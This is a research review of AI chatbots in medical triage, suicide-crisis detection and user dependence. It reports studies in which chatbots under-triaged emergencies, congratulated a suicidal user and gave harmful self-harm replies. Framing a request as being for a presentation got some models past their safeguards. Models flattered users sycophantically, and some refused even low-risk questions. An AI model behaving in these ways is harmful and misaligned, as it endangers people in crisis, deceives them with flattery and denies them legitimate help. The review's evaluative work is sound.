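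Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much the format affected the result. The original instructions required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. In their first study, they gave five models 17 newly written scenarios. The models were right 63.6% of the time under these constraints and 70.1% when they answered ordinary patient messages in their own words.

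In one asthma case, the answer format changed how often three models recommended emergency care. When they had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 replies, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they could answer freely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

In the second study, which used the 60 original cases, free text did not help. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four formats. Two AI judges assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

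| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With patient-style messages and free-text answers, the models appeared to under-triage half of the emergencies, almost the same rate as in the Mount Sinai test. But the replies were often safer than this rate implies, because many told the patient to get care the same day and to go to an emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high or they couldn't check it. The judges had to score the main recommendation, so they counted these replies as advising care within 24 to 48 hours.

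Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text replies in the patient's style made emergency care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now reject the general claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation fixes triage errors, but their results show that the measured failure rate can vary threefold with the format.

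In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this effect inside three small open models. They trained simple classifiers to identify emergencies from a model's internal activity as it processed a case. The classifiers scored between 0.95 and 1.00 with both answer formats, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The information about urgency was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter. Having to choose a letter made the smallest model less accurate but seemed to help the other two. As with signs of distress, a model's internal activity can contain the relevant information even when its response is wrong.

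The 52% figure comes from two medical problems and changes with the format, so it should not be used as a general rate for ChatGPT Health or for chatbots. The correct answer for the main problem is also open to dispute. The three Mount Sinai physicians held that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department, but a clinician who audited some of the later replies did not think this was the only defensible choice.

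Asthma is still a concern. When the case gave only symptoms, the six newer models recommended emergency care in 4 of 12 replies with the original prompt, and even less often in the other formats. ChatGPT Health chose the wrong letter, and its explanations also described the danger as not immediate. A patient who reads "within 24 to 48 hours" is probably more likely to wait two days than one who reads "today".

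The format is a less convincing explanation for the banner and anchoring results, because in both tests the researchers compared messages with the same instructions but different patient reports. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because it wasn't available in their region.

### When members of the public ask

In real use, a person decides what to tell the agent and what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied both decisions in an Oxford-led randomised trial, also published in *Nature Medicine*. From August to October 2024, 1,298 UK adults read medical scenarios and imagined they were the patient. The researchers assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally consult at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.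 Participants then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, that fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model. The participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without a chatbot. Participants left out much of the information the models needed, and they left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers.

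The researchers closely read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message left out important information in 16. Participants added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The chatbots in the trial mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants were poor at picking out the correct ones.

The models did less well at judging urgency, even when tested without users, choosing the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as participants who had no chatbot. Communication problems explain only some of these errors, because the models would have made many of them anyway.

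Small differences in wording could change the chatbot's advice. When two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Andrew Bean told Riddle that the participant who received the right advice had written of "the worst headache I've ever had". A doctor would have asked the other participant how severe the headache was and how quickly it came on, because patients often don't know which details are important.

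Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, and their results poorly predicted how real people did in each scenario. This is a reason for caution about every test that uses simulated patients, including the WhatsApp study.

The models in the trial are old, and OpenAI told Riddle that it has since corrected some of the problems. The participants also weren't ill, so the trial can't show how fear changes what people tell a chatbot.

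### Tests of newer models

OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. Hua and colleagues tested both abilities in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They rebuilt real medical exchanges as cases in which the patient reveals information in up to three stages. At each stage, the model had to either ask for more information or recommend self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care.

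Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care at 8 of the 51 stages that required it, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed at 10. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented reduced these numbers to 5 and 7, but Gemini Pro still failed at 19. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 also recommended urgent care in 16.5% of the replies where it wasn't needed.

The models did worse when the right action was to ask for more information. They asked in only 19.0% of replies without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. In one example, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT gave self-care advice, a long list of emergency signs and a list of possible causes, and put its questions at the end, where a dizzy person might not reach them.

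The figures for urgent care are more reliable than those for missed questions. GPT-5.5 classified all the replies, and two human reviewers each agreed with at least 95% of its judgements about whether a reply recommended urgent care. But one reviewer agreed with only 85% of its choices among the four actions, partly because many replies mixed questions with advice. A length limit may also have cut off some questions.

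None of these later studies retested ChatGPT Health, so we don't know whether it would still tell the asthma patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

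## How a suicidal or psychiatric crisis goes unnoticed or unanswered

An AI agent can help a person in crisis only if the person shows a sign of danger, the system classifies it as one, its risk estimate crosses a threshold, it responds suitably, and someone follows up. If each of these five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 59 of every 100 people in crisis would get through all five.

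Suppose a student talks to an AI agent most evenings. On Monday she writes that she has stopped sleeping. On Wednesday she asks how to find a good home for her cat, and on Friday she wants help with a letter thanking her sister for everything. A friend who heard all three would probably ask whether she was thinking of suicide, but the agent may treat each message separately, as a sleep problem, a question about pets and a writing task.

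### Signs that are indirect or scattered

People in acute distress often hint at it, or ask for information without saying why. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) found that all five models they audited had trouble with such messages, though several were generally reliable when someone disclosed a crisis openly. The models tended to answer factual questions about harm accurately and neutrally, even though models could label the same kind of message as a crisis when asked to classify it.

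Sometimes what a person writes is alarming only when its parts are read together. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a person wrote that they had just lost their job, then asked an apparently neutral factual question, and GPT-4o answered it.

Models can also miss a crisis when a user asks for help with a task. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on an evaluation in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. The student's letter to her sister could easily be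 a farewell note, but it also looks like many harmless thank-you letters.

Her three messages came on three different days. A detector that checks one message at a time can't combine them, and stored memory helps only if the system kept the right facts and retrieves them together. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, who had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's separate safety classifier missed it. The conversational model recognised the code and offered crisis resources, presumably because it still had the explanation.

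Some psychiatric crises don't look like distress. Shah and Morrin describe a man with manic psychosis who believed his brain had been perfected. A detector trained to find despair would have found little of it in his messages.

### Classifying a message

Experts often disagree about what counts as a crisis. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues asked four experts to label 206 messages from a collection of 12 public datasets, using six crisis categories: suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking behaviour. The experts' agreement averaged about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time.

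GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, agreed with the experts slightly more (0.645) than they agreed with one another. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for an expert at this task, but because experts disagree, any detector will look wrong to some clinicians. The experts rarely confused suicidal ideation with other categories, so the uncertainty matters most for anxiety and risk-taking.

The same model did much worse in a different test. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it sorted social media posts into nine categories. It missed 650 of 2,000 posts labelled as suicidal, or 32.5%. After further training on similar posts, it missed 9.1%. A conventional classifier that relied on words and phrases, including vocabulary for symptoms, missed 2.0%, and a combination of the two missed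 1.9%.

These results probably overstate how well a specialised detector would work on a stranger's message. The labels came from the forum where a post appeared or from what its author claimed, not from a clinician, so the classifier may have learned how members of a forum write. The 32.5% figure may also understate the general model's performance, because calling a suicidal post "depression" counted as a miss. Still, an inexpensive classifier trained for one purpose clearly can detect posts that a general model misses.

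### Where to set the threshold

A detector usually gives each conversation a score, and its developer sets the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million conversations involve a crisis. At a middle threshold, the detector catches 950 of these crises (95%) and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 conversations, which adds 9,990 false alarms. About 9% of the 10,940 alarms are real.

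| Threshold (invented figures) | Crises caught | Other conversations flagged | People missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds 40 more people in danger but raises almost 40,000 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. A helpline link only briefly annoys someone who doesn't need it, so a low threshold makes sense. A call to a relative or a visit from the police can do real harm if the alarm is false, so it needs a higher threshold, which means more people in danger won't get that help.

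A trained reader who spent ten minutes on each alarm at the middle threshold would need more than 1,800 hours to review them all. A developer can add a second, slower detector to check the first one's alarms. If it kept 98% of the real alarms and removed 90% of the false ones, nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real, but the number of people missed would rise from 50 to 69.

Asking is also an easier way for an agent to learn more. If it asked the student whether she was thinking of ending her life, her answer would usually be better evidence than any score based on her letter. She might deny it, so a "no" shouldn't cancel every other sign.

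Ajmani and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate covers explicit signs, so it would leave out people like the student.

### Choosing a response

A system can recognise a crisis and still respond badly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues gave 2,044 messages to five models released between July 2024 and September 2025. Each model answered every message three times, without any earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written by a team that included psychologists and people with experience of mental illness.

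| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look reassuring partly because 60% of the messages did not indicate a crisis. Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies to about one in six messages about self-harm. Many of its harmful replies began with a caution or a suggestion to see a professional, then gave the person what they had asked for. Such a reply could pass a quick check for supportive language.

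GPT-4o-mini scored the other models' replies as well as its own. Its scores were within one point of a human rater's 84% of the time, while two human raters were that close to each other 95% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between GPT-5 nano and Grok 4 Fast is too large to be explained by inaccurate scoring.

Few of GPT-4o-mini's replies were harmful, but many were bland. About 27% of its replies to suicidal messages got middling scores. It often wrote that it was sorry the person felt this way but could not provide the help they needed, and suggested talking to a professional.

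Chatbots built for mental health can also do badly. In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 24 mental health chatbots and five general models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They simulated a growing risk of suicide by sending each one a series of messages based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool. None of the 29 chatbots met the criteria for an adequate response, 15 met relaxed criteria for a marginal one, and 14 were inadequate.

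According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), one chatbot apparently mistook "I think I will do it" for a healthy goal, congratulated the user on being determined and asked about their plans. Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that even after the user had named a country, only slightly more than half gave the correct local number.

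The messages were scripted, and Emily Haroz of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention told Scienceline that they may not represent what real people write. The chatbots may also have improved, since the test was more than a year ago. Still, the messages were an easy test, and any chatbot that congratulated the user on a suicidal statement failed it.

Researchers disagree about the right response. Pichowicz thinks a chatbot should state plainly that it cannot help and that the person must seek professional help immediately. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues gave very similar replies from GPT-4o-mini only partial credit, because a stock refusal may make the person feel dismissed and less willing to seek help again. A plain refusal prevents the agent from acting as an untrained crisis counsellor, but it relies on the person contacting someone else, and many people turn to a chatbot because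 they don't feel able to do that.

Refusing too many questions also has drawbacks. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had already rated for risk, to Ash, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, 100 times each. The GPT models directly answered between 34% and 79% of the high-risk questions, while Ash answered none. But Ash also directly answered only about 5% of the very low-risk questions, compared with 100% for the GPT models. Someone worried about a relative might get little useful information from Ash.

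### Safeguards in long conversations

Most of these tests used a single message or a short script, while people in crisis may talk to an agent for hours or return to it for months. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Lawsuits over several deaths allege failures of this kind.

An AI agent may fail to notice or respond to a crisis for several likely reasons. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation, so a hundred pages of despair or intimacy can outweigh a short safety instruction at the start. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software may drop or summarise older messages, which can remove the person's disclosure of a suicide plan. If the user has established that everything is fiction, the model may continue the story instead of responding to a real crisis.

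Risk builds up with each reply, even if the safeguards don't weaken. Suppose, hypothetically, that each reply has a 0.3% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. Someone who received 200 replies would have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. A rate that looks negligible in tests of single messages can therefore be serious for the heaviest users.

Short attempts to get around a model's safeguards have mixed results. Stamatis and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which the user gradually reframed a request for dangerous information as academic or hypothetical. Ash and the GPT-5 models resisted almost every time. In another test, the researchers asked for harmful information about suicide or self-harm, then added that it was for a presentation. The share of harmful replies rose from 0.4% to 10% for Ash and from 44% to 54% for GPT-5.1, but fell from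 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. The researchers tested the GPT models without ChatGPT's instructions and extra safeguards, so ordinary users may see fewer harmful replies.

In October 2025, OpenAI described changes to ChatGPT that included reminders to take a break during long sessions and a system that moves sensitive conversations to safer models. Moving a conversation depends on detecting that it has become sensitive. Break reminders don't, but they could lead a suicidal person to close the app at three in the morning, when they may have no one else to talk to.

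### Follow-up after a crisis

A clinician who has helped someone through a suicidal crisis normally arranges to speak to them again, because the risk can stay high after the crisis eases. Consumer chatbots usually wait for the user to write first, so they don't check on someone who doesn't come back.

In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) examined what an agent with a memory does when the person does return. They built simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 people and varied the users' tone and health knowledge. Google's Gemma 4 31B played the assistant. The researchers ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each, and in two-thirds of the simulations the user had a crisis halfway through. Some users never mentioned it again, while others returned to it one to three times.

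Three mental health professionals helped to define what good support would include. The assistant often left out some of it:

| Type of crisis | Sessions with an omission, user never raised the crisis again | Sessions with an omission, user returned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 82.7% | 66.8% |
| Self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Suicidal ideation | 59.3% | 30.8% |

Most often, the assistant failed to follow up with the user or help plan the next steps. However, only 1.8% of sessions contained an unproductive act, such as invalidating the user's feelings, and 68.9% contained at least one thing the clinicians recommended. A test that looked only for harmful statements would therefore have rated this assistant highly.

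Min and colleagues also measured how often the assistant gave premature advice, meaning advice that urged longer-term steps on someone who still needed immediate support. When users returned to the crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm parts of the same conversations. Premature advice was most common when the user was overwhelmed and then withdrew, which is probably when suggesting long-term goals helps least.

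The assistant could also be slow to adjust after a crisis. After an anxiety crisis, 25.9% of its advice to users who were ready to move on still dealt with calming down, compared with 12.2% in calm periods.

These results come from one assistant talking to a small model that played the users, and AI judges did most of the labelling. Some omissions may also have been tactful. A person who never mentions a crisis again may not want a chatbot to bring it up, and Min and colleagues warn that checking in could be an unwelcome reminder as well as a protection. Tact doesn't explain the omissions when the user raises the subject, and the assistant still left out expected support in about a third of those sessions after suicidal thoughts and two-thirds after an anxiety crisis.

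### What happened in 20,000 real conversations

The best results come from real users. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations with Ash that users had agreed to share, half from September 2025 and half from December. Ash's conversational model can offer crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and shows a banner with resources when it confirms a risk of suicide.

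The researchers had a language model check each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800 conversations, and Ash's classifier had already caught 456 of them. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80 that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had still given crisis resources in 77 of these. The remaining three mentioned self-harm but not suicide. In one, the chatbot had persuaded the user to promise to contact a person but gave no number.

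The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800 conversations, but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those. Without them, the rate is 3 out of 536, or 0.56%. Even this is a lower limit, as the researchers acknowledge, because nobody reviewed the conversations that the language model hadn't flagged. In December, the researchers also sent a conversation for review only if the model had flagged it at least three times out of four, so they may have missed more of the subtle cases.

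The classifier alone did much worse than the whole system. It missed 80 of at most 536 conversations with a real risk, or at least 15%. Ash probably did so well mainly because of its second layer, the conversational model. A product that relied on a similar classifier without a well-trained conversational model would leave many more people without help.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, so they have a commercial interest in a good result. The paper gives the numbers at each stage, which makes the method easier to check than a company's unsupported assurance, but outsiders can't read the conversations. People who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't.

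Detecting a crisis is easier for a mental health app than for a general chatbot because a larger share of its users are at risk. Suppose 2.7% of conversations involve a real risk, which is the upper limit if at most 536 in 20,000 do. The hypothetical detector, which catches 95% of real crises and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations, would then be right about 72% of the time when it raises an alarm, instead of 9%. Ash's results therefore don't show how well the same safeguards would work on a general chatbot, where a crisis may appear among unrelated requests.

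The study also counted any appearance of crisis resources as a success, although a person can see a helpline number and not call it. ChatGPT Health's helpline banner would have failed this standard because it disappeared when researchers added normal blood test results.

### What helped people in a crisis

In a survey in May and June 2025, Ajmani and colleagues asked 53 US adults to write about a time they had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. Of these respondents, 36 had used ChatGPT. The researchers also interviewed 16 clinicians, advocates and other experts.

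After the conversation, 60% of respondents took a step that research supports: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One went to bed frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

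Helplines reduce immediate risk for the people who use them, but it is hard to get someone to move from a chatbot to a call. About a third of respondents had turned to AI because they feared that people would judge them, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. Calling a helpline would mean talking to another person, which they were trying to avoid.

The chatbot helped most clearly when it made it easier for users to contact other people. One respondent, who described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge", used it to get through the night and called their regular therapist in the morning. The experts suggested that an agent could help someone name the people who might support them, find a local service or practise what to say. With the student, the agent could ask directly about suicide, give her the helpline number and ask who could be with her tonight. It could then help her write a different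 message asking her sister to ring.

These accounts show that AI can act as a bridge, but not how often it does. The researchers recruited respondents through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. Of those respondents, 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. Anyone who died after a conversation with a chatbot could not take part. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts, and the researchers saw no transcripts. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot.

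An agent could also alert a trusted contact chosen by the user in advance, which would bring in another person without the user having to make the call. But 40% of respondents had turned to AI after a painful event involving someone close to them, and one had no support except the boyfriend they were having problems with. An alert to him could have made things worse. Some people might also stop telling the agent the truth if they expected alerts. Letting users choose, change and remove their contacts would reduce both risks, but alerts would not help people who have nobody to name.

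Calling the police is a still more drastic option. OpenAI said in 2025 that trained staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy. At the invented detector's middle threshold, automatic referral would send the police to more than ten people who were not in crisis for each one who was. Licensed services can hand a conversation to a clinician instead, but general chatbots usually have no clinician available.

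### What developers reported in 2026

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. The recent results for self-harm are mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that this model, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some from real use. The improvement extends to severe cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request. This is encouraging because Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found older models weak in such cases, but a comparison with an earlier model doesn't show how often the new one misses crises.

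Earlier system cards show how much a company's figures can depend on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model. On messages expressing an intention to self-harm, the August version scored 0.874 and the October version 0.933, where 1 is perfect. In OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card, published about two weeks later, both versions scored 0.893. On a separate mental health test, the October version still scored much higher than the August one, but GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883, down from the October version's 0.944.

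The score is also narrow. According to OpenAI, it measures whether a model avoided producing anything the company's policies forbid, so an assistant could do well without ever asking about a user's safety or planning a next step. Outside researchers are trying to develop broader tests. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the mental health care provider Spring Health, propose one for suicide risk in *VERA-MH* and have checked it against clinicians' judgements.

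In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations, but sometimes gave longer, more detailed replies than was desirable where the aim was to reduce harm.

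Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic found that it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests of all kinds somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the instructions on claude.ai again improved its behaviour. These instructions protect people who use Anthropic's website, but a company that builds a health agent on the same model has to write and test its own, or its users may get the weaker responses.

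## How reliance on the agent builds up

Most people who ask an AI agent about their health are not in crisis. They get a useful answer and return with another question. Over months, they may check its answers less, confide in it more or stop ringing the clinic. Trials show that people readily follow a chatbot's advice and grow fonder of it as they keep using it. The evidence that this makes them lonelier or less healthy is weaker, and little of it comes from people who are ill.

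### Three habits that are easy to confuse

Suppose a woman newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asks an agent what her blood sugar readings mean. She compares the first few answers with the clinic's leaflet, finds them right and stops checking. By the second month she is telling the agent every night that she is afraid of going blind, and she can't sleep until it replies. In the third month she cancels an appointment with the diabetes nurse because the agent has already answered her questions.

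A user may come to follow the agent's advice without checking it, need the agent to manage her fear, and use it in place of medical care. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, a man may accept every answer from a chatbot he finds tedious. A widow may need to talk to hers every evening but still see her doctor when she should.

Whether people follow advice too readily depends on how good the advice is. Suppose an agent's advice is right for 90 people out of 100, and 75 of the 100 follow it. Seven or eight of them will follow bad advice if they can't tell it from good advice, but none will if they spot every error. Because 75% follow the advice in both cases, researchers measuring over-reliance have to include some wrong suggestions and count how many people accept them.

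Following an agent without checking is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm or would soon become obvious. The woman with diabetes can safely ask it which foods contain starch. But if she is vomiting and asks whether to keep taking her tablets, the answer depends on which tablets they are and how well her kidneys work, and a mistake could put her in hospital. Her good experience so far doesn't justify much confidence. Even if she had checked 20 answers and found them all correct, the agent's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, and correct answers to easy questions are weak evidence that it will answer hard ones correctly.

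Checking a chatbot's health answers also takes work. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to think aloud while they used a GPT-4o chatbot to look into imagined health problems such as migraine and high blood pressure. The researchers point out that general chatbots give people little help in judging whether an answer is accurate, complete and relevant to them, and that people often don't realise how much effort that judgement takes.

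Researchers judge emotional dependence by what happens when the agent is unavailable, because there are no wrong answers to count. The rating guide in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, defines dependence as distress or difficulty functioning when the AI is unavailable, so heavy use alone doesn't qualify. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) also reject a limit based on how much support a person seeks. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, they consider reliance excessive when it is compulsive, crowds out other sources of support or weakens the person's ability to decide things alone.

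Nguyen and colleagues applied this definition to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI. They found at least one sign of emotional over-reliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They found evidence of harm in 12 conversations (10.5%). Most conversations with signs of over-reliance therefore showed no evidence of harm, although the transcripts may not show harm that happened offline.

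To find out whether people use an agent in place of care, researchers can ask whom they would turn to, how much time they spend with others, or whether they have skipped an appointment. The meaning of the answers depends on the care each person would otherwise have had. The woman with diabetes would have seen a nurse, who would have examined her feet and arranged tests she didn't know to ask about.

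### Whether people act on the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, tested how often people do what a chatbot suggests (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the advice.

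Of those who had discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People evidently often follow a chatbot's suggestions about hobbies too, or at least say they do. Participants followed advice about health more often (73.0%) than advice about careers (64.8%). The rates by topic must have been calculated on a different basis, because they are all below the overall rate of 75.6%.

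People who rated their problem as very severe were slightly less likely than others to follow the advice, but 62% still did. Whether people followed the advice did not clearly depend on how consequential, irreversible or time-consuming it was. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a possible sign that people misjudge where AI is competent, but people should follow some highly consequential advice, such as advice to see a doctor about chest pain.

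Most of the advice in the trial was also safe. The researchers trained a separate AI model on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, used it to check every reply, and replaced the replies it flagged. They later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The trial is good evidence that chatbots influence people, but because of the filter it can't show how many would have followed bad advice. It also didn't test whether the medical facts were right.

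The conversations had no more lasting benefit for well-being than a chat about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, participants who had discussed a problem scored lower on well-being than the control group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened in roughly 6 to 8% of participants in each group. Because the control group also talked to GPT-4o, the trial doesn't show how either kind of conversation compares with none. It also tested only a single session with volunteers from the general population, so it doesn't show what happens to someone who asks about the same illness every night.

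### The appeal of agreement

People may come back to a chatbot because it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examined this in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, because the human rate was zero in one of the three sets of messages. In that set, Reddit users had asked whether they had behaved badly and the community had decided that they had, yet the models affirmed their actions in 51% of cases.

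The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or didn't. After eight rounds of conversation, those whose chatbot affirmed them felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments where participants read a single reply about an imagined conflict.

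Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again, though the researchers didn't track whether they did. Still, such a preference would add to the commercial pressure for engagement.

A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. The chatbot's agreement had the same effect when its tone was neutral and when participants believed a person had written the reply. Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by making the chatbot sound less friendly.

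The experiments by Cheng and colleagues involved personal conflicts, not health decisions. A patient who has stopped taking a medicine after an argument with a doctor is in a similar position, and a chatbot that agrees with the patient might make it harder to go back. But unlike a quarrel with a friend, a disagreement about health can sometimes be settled by a blood test, and people may give up a mistaken belief about their health more easily when they get worse.

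### Five days of conversation

Reliance may also grow because the agent remembers the user. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) with 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no stored information, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

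Participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, to find it more competent and useful, and to be more willing to take its advice. These changes were small, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations per session, but they continued over the five days. Neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot or made their closeness grow faster.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure caused most of the changes. Their design gives weaker evidence for this than for the claim that personalisation made little difference. Every participant talked to a chatbot daily, so there was no comparison group to show how attitudes would have changed without one. The topic also changed each day, and the analysis excluded the tenth of participants who dropped out, some of whom may have liked the chatbot least.

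Personalisation affected people's response to advice, but not consistently. Both personalised groups were less willing than the others to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, perhaps because it seemed to know too much too soon. In the UK trial, by contrast, giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. An agent that has read someone's medical record might seem intrusive or well informed, and five days is too short to show which impression would last.

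After the fifth session, the researchers tested over-reliance directly. Participants suggested unusual uses for a household object and could accept ideas from the AI, some of which were impossible. The researchers led them to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, though everyone received the full amount. The personalised groups accepted no more impossible ideas than the group without personalisation. The researchers gave this test only once, so it can't show whether five days of conversation had made anyone more gullible. People may also be more careful with advice about their medicines than with ideas for using a household object.

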